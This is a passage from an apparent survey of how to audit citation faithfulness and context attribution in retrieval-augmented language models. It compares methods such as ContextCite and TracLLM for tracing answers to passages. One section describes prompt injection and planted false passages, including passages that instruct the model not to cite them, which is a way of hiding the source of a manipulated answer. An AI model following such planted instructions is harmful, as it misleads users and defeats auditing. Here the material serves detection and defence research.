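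Khan and Bhuyan always put the planted words at the end of the passage, so their rates may partly reflect that position. Varying the position would be an easy improvement.

### Training for correct answers did not help

Developers increasingly train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. Training an agent to find correct answers might also make it better at citing the passages it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B model. The table gives each agent's attributable rate for retrieved passages that it had not cited for the claim.

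| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did significantly better than the base model. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, although the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement could have gone unnoticed.

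This is roughly what one would expect from the reward. An agent gets the same reward for answering "Heath Ledger" whether it cites the article about him or the cartoon, so training doesn't favor either citation. An auditor shouldn't assume that a product's citations have become more faithful just because its answers have become more accurate.

However, the test gave the agents five fixed passages and one chance to answer, whereas they had been trained to run their own searches over several turns. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The test could measure citations only on the questions each agent answered.

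### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan found that planting four words could redirect up to about one citation in seven. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia, which is a stronger claim than their measurement supports. Before they planted the words, the Joker answer cited an article that supported it and that the model may well have read.

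The Joker case does not show that the answer came from memory. The model might have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 in both runs and then chosen the citation by looking for matching words. If so, its original citation would be faithful by the three-part definition, since passage 1 supported the claim and influenced it, although the model would have picked the right passage partly by luck. The planting test shows how easily the model can be misled into citing the wrong passage, but it does not show where the model's answers come from.

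It can also miss post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that supports the claim. If the model looks carefully, it would ignore the cartoon and keep citing the article, just as a model that had used the article would. The table compares four hypothetical models, assuming that none of them reads a false fact and rejects it.

| Source of the answer | How the model picks its citation | Citation after planting | Answer after substitution of a false fact |
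| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The passages | Cites the passage it used | stays | changes |
| The passages | Matches words | may move | changes |
| Memory | Finds a passage that supports the claim | stays | stays |
| Memory | Matches words | may move | stays |

All four models could pass a support check on the original answer. Substitution gives information about the first column and planting gives information about the second, so an auditor who can set the context should run both. The two rates can differ because a model can take an answer from one passage and cite another.

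Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation can also move for a legitimate reason, since the passage does contain the words once the auditor has planted them. A model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite any passage that contains the claim, and this becomes more reasonable as the auditor plants more of the claim.

For example, suppose the model answers "Customers have fourteen days to return goods" and cites the shop's return policy. Khan and Bhuyan's rule picks the four consecutive words with the most letters, "Customers have fourteen days". If these words are planted at the end of a passage about gift cards, that passage states most of the claim, and a careful human might cite it too. The words "to return goods" would be a fairer choice, because they match the answer without giving the number of days.

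Wallat and colleagues checked whether their doctored passages could support an answer. Where Command R+ had cited a doctored passage, they asked the question again with only that passage in the context. The model produced the original statement 14% to 21% of the time, compared with roughly 30% to 40% with the passages it had originally cited. So most of the doctored passages were probably not enough to produce the answer, but the comparison is not very clean, because the model usually failed to reproduce the statement even with the original passages.

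Khan and Bhuyan suggest reading a sample of the redirected citations by hand to see how many have an innocent explanation, but they did not do this themselves. An auditor could also plant two sets of words in separate runs, one that contains the answer and one that only resembles the sentence around it. If only the words with the answer redirect the citation, the model may be citing evidence for the answer, though from an unreliable passage. If the other words also redirect it, the model is more likely to be matching text.

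### Authorship labels also affect citations

Irrelevant details other than words copied from the answer can also change a citation. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and an early version of GPT-4 ten documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. Each document carried a note attributing it to either a human or a language model. In one version of the experiment, only the notes changed.

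All three models cited more accurately when the notes attributed the document with the answer to a human and the rest to a language model. On Natural Questions, with the original human-written documents, 57.4% of Llama 3's citations pointed to the right document with those notes, compared with 45.7% when the notes were reversed. For GPT-4, the shares were 69.1% and 65.8%. Across the main experiments, the preference for human authorship changed citation scores by 3 to 18 percentage points. These models are old, and GPT-4 showed the smallest effect, so current models may be less sensitive.

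The answers changed much less. Llama 3 answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with the favourable notes and 78.4% with the reversed ones, while GPT-4 did slightly better with the reversed notes. Since only one document contained the answer, the notes seem to have affected which documents the models cited more than where they got their answers.

But labels can also affect which passage a model bases its answer on. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models preferred facts attributed to governments or newspapers over facts attributed to individuals, though repeating a fact from a less credible source could reverse this. If a changed label leads a model to report a different fact and cite the passage that states it, the new citation may be faithful. An auditor who changes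 a label therefore needs to compare the answers as well as the citations, and should keep titles, bylines and site names fixed in every other test.

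## How can influence be assigned to individual passages?

A model's citations don't reliably identify the passages behind its answer, so an auditor has to infer each passage's influence from how the answer changes when the context changes. Testing every combination of $n$ passages would take $2^n$ requests, which is 1,024 for ten passages and more than a million for twenty. Leave-one-out testing, which removes one passage at a time, takes only $n + 1$ requests, but it misses the influence of two passages that share a fact, because the model can still get the fact from the one that remains. Context attribution methods test a limited number of subsets and estimate each passage's influence from the results.

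### Fitting scores to random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the method that most later work builds on or uses for comparison. They divide the context into sources, usually sentences, and proceed as follows:

1. Generate an answer with the full context.
2. Draw a random subset of the sources, keeping each one with probability 1/2.
3. Compute the probability $p$ that the model gives to the original answer when it sees only that subset.
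4. Convert $p$ to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, known as its logit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 32 times, then fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present.

A source's score is its weight in the linear model. Converting the probability to a logit in step 4 helps because a logit, like a sum of weights, can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. This logit is calculated from the answer's probability alone, so it differs from the raw token score that is also called a logit. The fitted model is a linear surrogate, which only predicts the effect of removing sources and is different from an open stand-in model.

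Thirty-two subsets can be enough even for a long context, because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context had 98 sentences, and an ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. They instead use LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The number of subsets it needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

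To see what the scores mean, suppose the model says that a shop accepts returns for fourteen days, and the context has three passages. A is the returns policy, B is a help page and C is about gift cards. The table gives the logit of the answer "fourteen" for each subset of passages in three situations. A logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95, 2 to about 0.88 and −4 to about 0.02.

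| Passages in the context | Only A states the period | A and B both state it | Only A states it, but the model also remembers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| C | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| B | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score of A | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Score of B | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Score of C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

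Fitting ordinary least squares to all eight subsets gives each passage a score equal to the average logit when it is present minus the average when it is absent. LASSO would shrink the scores a little. When A and B both state the period, leave-one-out would give each a score of zero. Random subsets sometimes omit both, so both get positive scores.

But the linear model doesn't describe that situation well. It predicts a logit of 1.25 with one copy and 4.75 with two, while the true value is 3 in both cases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to have trouble when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest holding back a few subsets to check the linear model's predictions before trusting its scores.

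They describe two other ways the scores can mislead. A model might write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so it may get no sources even though the birth year came from the context. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, as when "he" starts to refer to a different person.

### Two measures of a good score

Nobody has a list of the sentences a model really used, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge scores by how well they predict the effect of removing sources. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how much less likely the original answer becomes when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are gone. If $R$ is the answer, $Q$ the question, $C$ the context and $T_k$ those $k$ sources, then

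$$\text{Drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q)$$

When only passage A contains the return period, removing it causes a drop of about 4.0. When passages A and B both contain it, removing either one alone causes no drop, and removing both causes a drop of 4.0.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. The researcher draws new random subsets, adds up the scores of the sources in each one, and checks whether the subsets with higher totals also give the answer a higher probability:

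$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{p(R \mid S_j, Q)\}_j,\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} w_i\Big\}_j\Big)$$

Here $S_j$ is a subset, $w_i$ is the score of source $i$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings match. Over the eight subsets in the table, the LDS is 1 when only A states the period and about 0.82 when A and B both do.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small open models, on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. With 32 subsets, their method matched or beat scores based on leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights, which measure how strongly the model links one token to another, did almost as well as their method on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

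### Getting by with fewer requests or less access

Each ContextCite score requires at least 32 extra runs, and each run must return the probability of a fixed answer, which most closed services don't offer. An auditor could estimate that probability from repeated runs, but at 20 runs per subset, 32 subsets would take 640 requests for one answer. Several later methods try to reduce the number of runs or the access required.

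In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) try to approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation. One shortcut is to remove each paragraph in turn, keep only the paragraphs whose removal had the largest effect, and then test single sentences within those. For 100 sentences in ten paragraphs, keeping two paragraphs would take 32 runs instead of 101, many with a much shorter prompt. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences individually.

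Liu and colleagues' other main shortcut is to compute the scores on a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the answer, and the small one supplies the probabilities of that answer after each removal. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combining these shortcuts with the reuse of earlier calculations made attribution more than 300 times faster. The largest savings require a small open model from the target's family, which many closed models lack. Because the scores are meant to reproduce leave-one-out, they also have its problem with repeated facts.

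*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches long contexts by elimination. It divides the passages into a few groups, scores each group, keeps the best $K$, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds one passage. Its main scoring rule is based on Shapley values, from game theory. The rule adds the groups to the context one at a time, in many random orders, and credits each group with how much it raises the probability of the answer. A standard Shapley value averages all of a group's credits, but *TracLLM* averages only the largest fifth, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning adds little until the rest of the chain is present.

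With 200 passages, $K = 5$ and 20 random orders, the search takes about 1,200 requests, compared with 4,000 for Shapley values computed passage by passage. To test it, Wang and colleagues planted five false passages among the 50 retrieved for each question, so that Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer. On Natural Questions, TracLLM found 89% of the planted passages, ContextCite 83% and leave-one-out 24%. Leave-one-out did poorly because when one planted passage was removed, the other four still led the model to the wrong answer.

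But a much simpler test did nearly as well. Giving the model one passage at a time and measuring how likely the answer was found 87% of the planted passages in about an eightieth of the computing time. This works when each passage can produce the answer by itself. When Wang and colleagues planted two passages that worked only together, testing passages one at a time found 36% of them, while TracLLM found 91%. For that experiment they used GPT-4o mini and replaced the answer's probability with BLEU, a measure of word overlap between each new answer and the original.

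Pan and colleagues reduce the number of requests by choosing subsets adaptively. Their method treats the choice as a bandit problem, where the goal is to find the best options in few trials. After each request, it updates its estimate of every passage's weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then draws a plausible set of weights from those estimates and includes the passages whose drawn weights are positive. As a result, it tests promising passages and passages with uncertain weights more often.

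On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and 40 requests, removing the sentence this method ranked highest lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.521, compared with 0.475 for a standard Shapley estimator and 0.429 for ContextCite. The method's advantage is largest with very few requests. At 100 requests, the Shapley estimator was slightly ahead when the test removed the top three or five sentences. Each request also depends on the previous result, so the auditor can't send them all at once, as they could with ContextCite. Pan and colleagues call the setting black-box because they reached the models through commercial interfaces, but both models were open.

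Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use only the text of prompts and answers. They collect answers from the target model and train a small network to tell real pairs of prompt and answer from mismatched ones. They then use that network to train a second one, the interpreter, to pick out the prompt sentences that best fit a given sentence of the answer. Training takes 20,000 requests to the target model, after which the interpreter needs none. They compare this with a text-only method related to ContextCite that takes 1,000 requests per prompt, so the interpreter takes fewer requests in total when there are more than 20 prompts.

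Rezaee and colleagues tested the interpreter by measuring how well a model could still produce a statement from the chosen sentences alone, then from all the others, and taking the difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.108 when scored with an entailment model, close to the 0.131 of the 1,000-request method. When scored by similarity of meaning, the interpreter's gap was 0.023, compared with 0.301 for the 1,000-request method and 0.240 for matching words between the prompt and the answer. The task was to write biographies from lists of facts, and they did not test retrieved passages.

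The interpreter also has a deeper limitation for tracing where an answer came from. Once trained, it takes only the prompt and the answer as input. If a model takes "Berlin" from a document in one run and from its weights in another, but the prompt and answer are the same, the interpreter must give the same scores.

| Method | What the auditor must observe | Requests to the target model | Main result |
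| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | Probability of a fixed answer | 32 or more per answer | Matched or beat four simpler kinds of score |
| AttriBoT (Liu and colleagues) | Probability of a fixed answer, from the target or a smaller relative | Fewer than leave-one-out, or none if the relative does all the scoring | More than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out |
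| TracLLM (Wang and colleagues) | Probability of a fixed answer, or text alone | About 1,200 for 200 passages | Found 89% of planted passages in one test |
| Bandit sampling (Pan and colleagues) | Probability of a fixed answer | 20 to 100 per answer | Beat ContextCite at 40 requests on HotpotQA |
| Trained interpreter (Rezaee and colleagues) | Text | 20,000 for training, then none | Close to a 1,000-request method on one measure, far behind on another |

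### Scores fall when the model already knows the fact

In the last column of the three-passage example, passage A states the return period as clearly as before, but its score is 1 instead of 7. The model can produce the answer without A, so removing A has little effect. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested how much this affects real attribution methods by controlling what the models had learned.

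Trinh and colleagues trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents and held back a second collection. The training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, asked without any context, from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. For each of 1,987 questions, they built a context from six relevant passages, three from the documents the model had studied and three from the held-out collection. They ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal states for the answer with those for the context.

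They use four measures:

- **Base-model score:** This tests whether the top-ranked passages help the original model, before the extra training, to answer correctly. It is $\sqrt{U \times N}$, where $U$ is the fraction of the context's benefit that remains with only the top $k$ passages, and $N$ is the fraction lost when those passages are removed.
- **Consistency:** This compares the ranking of the passages before and after the extra training, with most of the weight on the top few places. Identical rankings score 1.
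- **Preservation:** This is the harmonic mean of the base-model score and consistency, so a method needs both to do well.
- **Source separation:** This is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as studied or not studied. Guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows consistency and the base-model score for the top three passages.

| Method | Consistency: Llama3-8B | Consistency: Qwen3-8B | Consistency: Qwen3-32B | Base-model score: Llama3-8B | Base-model score: Qwen3-8B | Base-model score: Qwen3-32B |
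| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

TracLLM was generally best at finding passages that helped the original model, but its rankings were among the least stable. No method's preservation score exceeded 0.48. The consistency figures indicate even less stability than they appear to, because two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.32.

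Such low agreement makes it hard to say how much of the change comes from new knowledge. The rankings might also have changed if the models had been trained on unrelated documents, and ContextCite's rankings depend partly on which random subsets it draws. Running attribution twice on the same model, and also on a model trained on unrelated text, would separate these causes. Some of the base-model figures are noisy too. For Llama3-8B, removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75% of the context's benefit, while removing its top two eliminated only 38%.

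The change in the scores themselves is more convincing. After the extra training, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell, as expected if the models relied less on the passages. TokenShapley's scores barely changed. It doesn't use the probability of the answer, but it was no better at identifying where knowledge came from.

Every method performed close to chance on source separation, and the best result was 0.52. Attribution methods don't label sources, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that treat a relatively high score as a sign that a passage was new to the model and a low score as a sign that the model had been trained on it.

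This test may be unfair to the methods because it keeps only questions that the trained model answers correctly with no context and the original model gets wrong. The trained model can answer these questions without either kind of passage, so removing an unfamiliar one may change the answer as little as removing a familiar one. The labels also record only whether a passage was in the training documents, and a method that can't detect this could still help an auditor find out whether an answer came from memory. The result does show that an auditor can't sort the passages in a context into known and new by comparing their scores.

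### Why tests based on removal miss the problem

Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual evaluations can't detect this failure because they remove passages, just as the methods do. In the three-passage example, A's score falls from 7 to 1 when the model has memorized the return period. But subsets with A still have the highest totals and still give "fourteen" the highest probability, so the LDS is 1 in both cases.

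The top-$k$ drop does shrink, from about 4.0 to 0.08, but researchers use it to compare methods on the same model and the same answers. No passage's removal has an effect larger than 0.08, so a method that ranks A first still scores best. In both evaluations, a score counts as good if it correctly predicts that removing the passage will have little effect, whether or not the model used the passage.

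Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated the low scores and don't regard them as errors. In their view, if a model already knows something and doesn't rely on the context, a causal score should be low even for a source that supports the statement. Trinh and colleagues want a passage that contributes to a correct answer to keep its score regardless of what the model already knows. That is an odd requirement for a causal measure, since the passage makes less difference to a model that knows the fact. A score that ignored the model's knowledge would be closer to a measure of support, which an auditor can assess by comparing the texts.

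Trinh and colleagues are right, however, that a low score is ambiguous, because the model may still have used the passage, as with any removal test. This matters beyond audits because developers have begun to use such scores in training. In SelfCite, which Trinh and colleagues mention, the reward for a citation depends on how much the cited text affects the answer's probability. If the model already knows a fact well, citing the right passage would be rewarded almost no more than citing an irrelevant one.

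An auditor can reduce the ambiguity by also measuring the probability of the answer with no passages at all. The intercept of ContextCite's linear model estimates this as the logit for an empty context. In the three-passage example, the intercept is −4 when only A states the period and 2 when the model can also produce it from memory. Measuring the value directly is safer because the estimate can be wrong. When A and B repeat the fact, the intercept is −2.25, but the true logit is −4. If the answer is unlikely without passages, memory doesn't explain low scores, provided that the prompt allows the model to answer from memory. If the answer is likely without them, low scores don't establish whether it came from memory or from the passages.

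### Tracing a wrong or manipulated answer

Attribution scores are most useful when the model would be unlikely to give the answer without the context. Wang and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the context included a Reddit joke. A model is unlikely to have learned that advice as a fact, so removing the joke should have a large effect on the answer, and the joke should get a high score.

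Deliberate attacks usually have the same structure. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document so that the model follows it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on such attacks, and the injected text was the highest-scoring source more than 95% of the time, though their sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini had only about 20 examples each. In one apparent miss, the model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester's death instead of the planted text. The model also refused when the planted text was removed, so ContextCite had identified the real cause.

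Wang and colleagues also tested removing the passages that TracLLM ranked highest. With three false passages planted per question on Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the planted answer 50% of the time. Removing TracLLM's top five passages reduced that to 7%, close to the 5% with no attack. On GPT-4o mini, the text-only version found 90% of the passages containing injected instructions, and after their removal the attack never succeeded.

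Asking the model to name the responsible passages is cheaper but easier for an attacker to manipulate. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which passages had led to the answer, it identified 88% of the false passages for Natural Questions. It identified 50% when the false passages also included instructions not to cite them.

Wang and colleagues prove that their search, when it uses Shapley values, finds every responsible passage if two conditions hold. The model must give the answer exactly when all of the responsible passages are present, or exactly when at least one of them is, and $K$ must be large enough to include them all. Since the model must never give the answer when all of those passages are missing, the guarantee covers planted falsehoods but not facts that the model remembers.

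Wrong answers can also come from the assistant's memory. If it repeats the shop's old thirty-day period this way, "thirty" would be likely even with no passages, so no passage would get a high score for it. The current policy might get a negative score, since removing it would make "thirty" more likely.

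## Can token probabilities tell remembered claims from retrieved ones?

An answer's probability without any passages helps to interpret a low attribution score, and can also serve as a separate test. If a service returns log-probabilities, the auditor asks the question with and without the passages and compares the probability of the token that carries the fact. A large rise when the passages are included suggests that the model needed them, and a small rise suggests that the fact was already stored in its weights.

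### Three ways to compare the two runs

Let $v$ be the decisive token, such as "fourteen" in an answer about a shop's return period. Let $P_C$ be the model's probabilities for the next token with the passages, and $P_0$ its probabilities without them, after the same opening words of the answer. The simplest comparison is the change in log-probability:

$$\Delta \log p = \log P_C(v) - \log P_0(v)$$

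The change in entropy compares how uncertain the model is in the two runs. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens:

$$\Delta H = H(P_0) - H(P_C), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_t P(t) \log P(t)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using their average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P_C + P_0)$:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_C(t) \log \frac{P_C(t)}{M(t)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_0(t) \log \frac{P_0(t)}{M(t)}$$

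The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two token distributions is 0 when they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this divergence to rank context sentences, removing one at a time and adding up the divergence over the answer's tokens.

Suppose the model answers "fourteen" for two shops, a famous one whose policy it has memorised and a small one it has never encountered. To keep the sums short, the table treats all tokens other than "fourteen" and "thirty" as a single token.

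| | Small shop | Famous shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "fourteen" / "thirty" / other, with passages | 0.96 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.03 / 0.01 |
| "fourteen" / "thirty" / other, without passages | 0.10 / 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Change in log-probability | 2.26 | 0.06 |
| Change in entropy | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| JSD | 0.45 | 0.007 |

All three measures are much larger for the small shop, but they can disagree. If the model had strongly favored "thirty" without the passages, with probabilities of 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01, the change in entropy would be 0, as if the passages had no effect, while the change in log-probability would be 3.47 and the JSD 0.55.

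The change in log-probability is also the easiest to get from a hosted model, because $v$ only has to be in the top K in both runs. The other two measures use the whole vocabulary, so an auditor who sees probabilities for 20 tokens can only approximate them.

### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues tested how well such measures identify remembered claims. They labeled a claim as remembered if the model kept the original value after the edit in the substitution experiment, and they scored the same claims with ten methods.

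Two of the methods come from papers about related problems. *ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) compares how predictable an answer is with and without the context. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer with and without retrieval, then uses the model's probabilities to choose between the two answers. The table gives each method's AUROC on the three models with the most reliable or most relevant results, and its mean over all six models.

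| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSD at the decisive token | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.671 | 0.789 |
| Change in entropy at the decisive token | 0.779 | 0.743 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
| ConSens | 0.619 | 0.739 | 0.665 | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency of the passage | 0.596 | 0.670 | 0.644 | 0.674 |
| Change in log-probability over the sentence | 0.596 | 0.683 | 0.643 | 0.669 |
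| Leave-one-out, sum of the drops | 0.559 | 0.679 | 0.611 | 0.615 |
| Leave-one-out, largest drop | 0.541 | 0.656 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Necessity of the passage | 0.565 | 0.585 | 0.598 | 0.594 |
| Entailment by the passages | 0.526 | 0.506 | 0.540 | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin | 0.512 | 0.421 | 0.435 | 0.462 |

The token-level measures did best, followed by the sentence-level ones, and scores for single passages were mostly lower still. Abbas and colleagues reimplemented what these methods compute instead of running the published systems. None of the methods was designed to find remembered claims.

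ContextCite, run as published on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random subsets per claim, had an AUROC of 0.507, which is about chance. This is probably in part because a claim can score low either when the model remembers the fact or when several passages repeat it. Removing all the passages at once keeps repetition from lowering the score, which may be why ConSens did better than leave-one-out.

TrustMargin's poor result has more to do with its purpose, which is to choose between the answers a model gives with and without retrieval. When the two answers are the same, the method compares the answer with itself and the score is exactly zero. That is sensible when there is nothing to choose between, but the score then can't distinguish remembered claims from retrieved ones when memory and passages agree.

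The average of 0.79 somewhat overstates how well the token-level measures work, because it includes Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the highest AUROC but only six remembered claims. Within the Qwen family, the AUROC for the change in entropy fell steadily with size, from 0.877 for the smallest model to 0.743 for the largest. Larger models have probably memorized more of the answers, including many that they still take from the passages, so memorization is less useful for telling remembered claims from retrieved ones. If that trend continues, the method would do worse on the much larger models that companies host.

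### Why one token is better than a sentence

A sentence in these answers has roughly a dozen tokens, and usually only one carries the disputed value. In the two-shop example, the change in log-probability at "fourteen" differs by 2.20 between the shops, but averaging over twelve tokens shrinks that difference to 0.18. Changes at the other eleven tokens can easily outweigh it, because a passage also makes its own wording more likely. If the policy refers to "customers", the model becomes more likely to write "customers" than "shoppers", whether or not it knew the return period.

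The improvement over the sentence-level change in log-probability was statistically significant on three of the six models, but not on Qwen2.5-14B or Llama-3.1-8B. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, found a similar benefit when detecting sentences that the passages don't support. Scoring each sentence separately instead of the whole answer raised AUROC by 0.033 to 0.071 on three datasets. The method was weakest on short factual questions, where the scoring model could answer from memory, so its probabilities barely changed when the passages were removed.

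Abbas and colleagues knew which token to score because they had chosen the value to edit. A product that checks its own answers wouldn't have that information. To simulate this, they scored every year or number in each answer (about four) and kept the most suspicious score. On Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The disputed value ranked first in 51% of answers, compared with 26% expected by chance. An auditor who writes the questions mostly avoids this drop in AUROC because they know which fact each question is about.

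### ConSens and its separate scoring model

Vankov and colleagues deal with uninformative words by ignoring some of them. They leave out words that appear in the question and common function words such as "the" and "and". For each remaining word they compute the perplexity, which for a single word is 1 divided by its probability, and they average these over the answer. If $E$ is the average with an empty context and $F$ the average with the full one, the ConSens score simplifies to

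$$\text{ConSens} = \frac{E - F}{E + F}$$

A score near 1 means the context made the answer much more likely, and a score around or below 0 means it didn't help. In the paper's example, the answer describes David Baker as a biochemist and computational biologist. A passage about Baker's work on designing proteins lowers the average perplexity from about 3,980 to 186, for a score of 0.91. The word "biologist" hardly affects the result, because its perplexity is below 2 with or without the passage. The average depends almost entirely on the least expected words, which often contain the facts.

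ConSens suits hosted models because it needs only the text of their answers. Vankov and colleagues had ChatGPT or GPT-4o write the answers and computed the probabilities with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. In three experiments, the AUROCs were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.88.

These figures are much better than the 0.70 that Abbas and colleagues report, but the task was easier. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote different answers with and without the context, so the scoring model could use differences in their content. In the other two, GPT-4o always had the context, and Vankov and colleagues changed only the scoring model's input. None of the experiments compared the same sentence produced from memory and from a passage.

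A separate scoring model also lacks some facts that the hosted model learned in training. If GPT-4o produces one of these, such as an obscure date, and cites a passage that happens to contain it, the passage makes the date far more likely under Llama 3.2 1B, which never learned it. The score is then high although GPT-4o didn't use the passage. A larger scoring model would have learned more such dates, but also more of the facts that the hosted model took from the context, which would lower the scores for those facts. In the retrieval experiment, AUROC fell slightly as the scoring model grew, from 0.88 with 1 billion parameters to 0.82 with 70 billion.

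### What the model knew and what it used

Abbas and colleagues found that token probabilities measured with the passages in place were indistinguishable from chance at separating remembered claims from retrieved ones on five of six models. On the sixth and smallest model they were below chance, but that result rests on six remembered claims. On Qwen2.5-7B, the entropy at the decisive token had an AUROC of 0.501 with the passages and 0.778 without them. Subtracting one entropy from the other gave an AUROC of 0.776, no better than the run without passages alone.

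For both shops, the model gives "fourteen" a probability of 0.96 when the policy is in the prompt, and that number doesn't indicate what the model would have answered without the policy. An auditor who records only the log-probabilities of a product's ordinary answers therefore learns almost nothing about where the answers came from, even when the probabilities are high.

Nearly all of the useful signal therefore comes from a run without the retrieved passages, so the detector measures the model's prior knowledge rather than its use of the passages.

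Abbas and colleagues checked how often the two come apart by asking Qwen2.5-7B for each value with no context:

| Could the model produce the value unaided? | Claims | Kept the original value after the edit | Followed the edited passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 191 (86.8%) |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 199 (97.1%) |

Claims were more than four times as likely to come from memory when the model already knew the answer, which explains why the detector works at all. But the model followed the passages for most of the answers it knew. Among the 220 known claims, which include nearly all the claims the detector is meant to catch, its AUROC was only 0.651.

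Even 0.651 may overstate how well it identifies the source of an ordinary answer. In some of the cases labelled as remembered, the model may have read the false value and rejected it, which wouldn't happen if the passage and the model's memory agreed.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, are more pessimistic about relying on outputs. They compared the outputs of nine open models with and without a Wikipedia passage, and tried to tell whether the passage was likely to have been in the training data. Features from the generated text and token probabilities had a mean AUROC of 0.579. Adding features from the models' internal states raised the AUROC to 0.71–0.95. The passages treated as likely training data dated from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so the classifier may partly have detected newer material. They also stress that a passage's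 presence in the training data doesn't show which source a model used for a particular answer.

The measurement is more useful for ruling out memory as the source of an answer. An auditor can then reserve the more demanding substitution tests for answers the model could have produced from memory.

### When flagging a claim is worthwhile

A company might still want to use the detector to put a warning on suspicious citations. Whether that helps depends on precision, the share of warnings that are right. Let $c$ be the cost of leaving a remembered claim unflagged, relative to the cost of flagging a sound citation. A correct flag saves $c$ and a wrong one costs 1, so with precision $p$ the average gain per flag is

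$$pc - (1 - p) = p(1 + c) - 1$$

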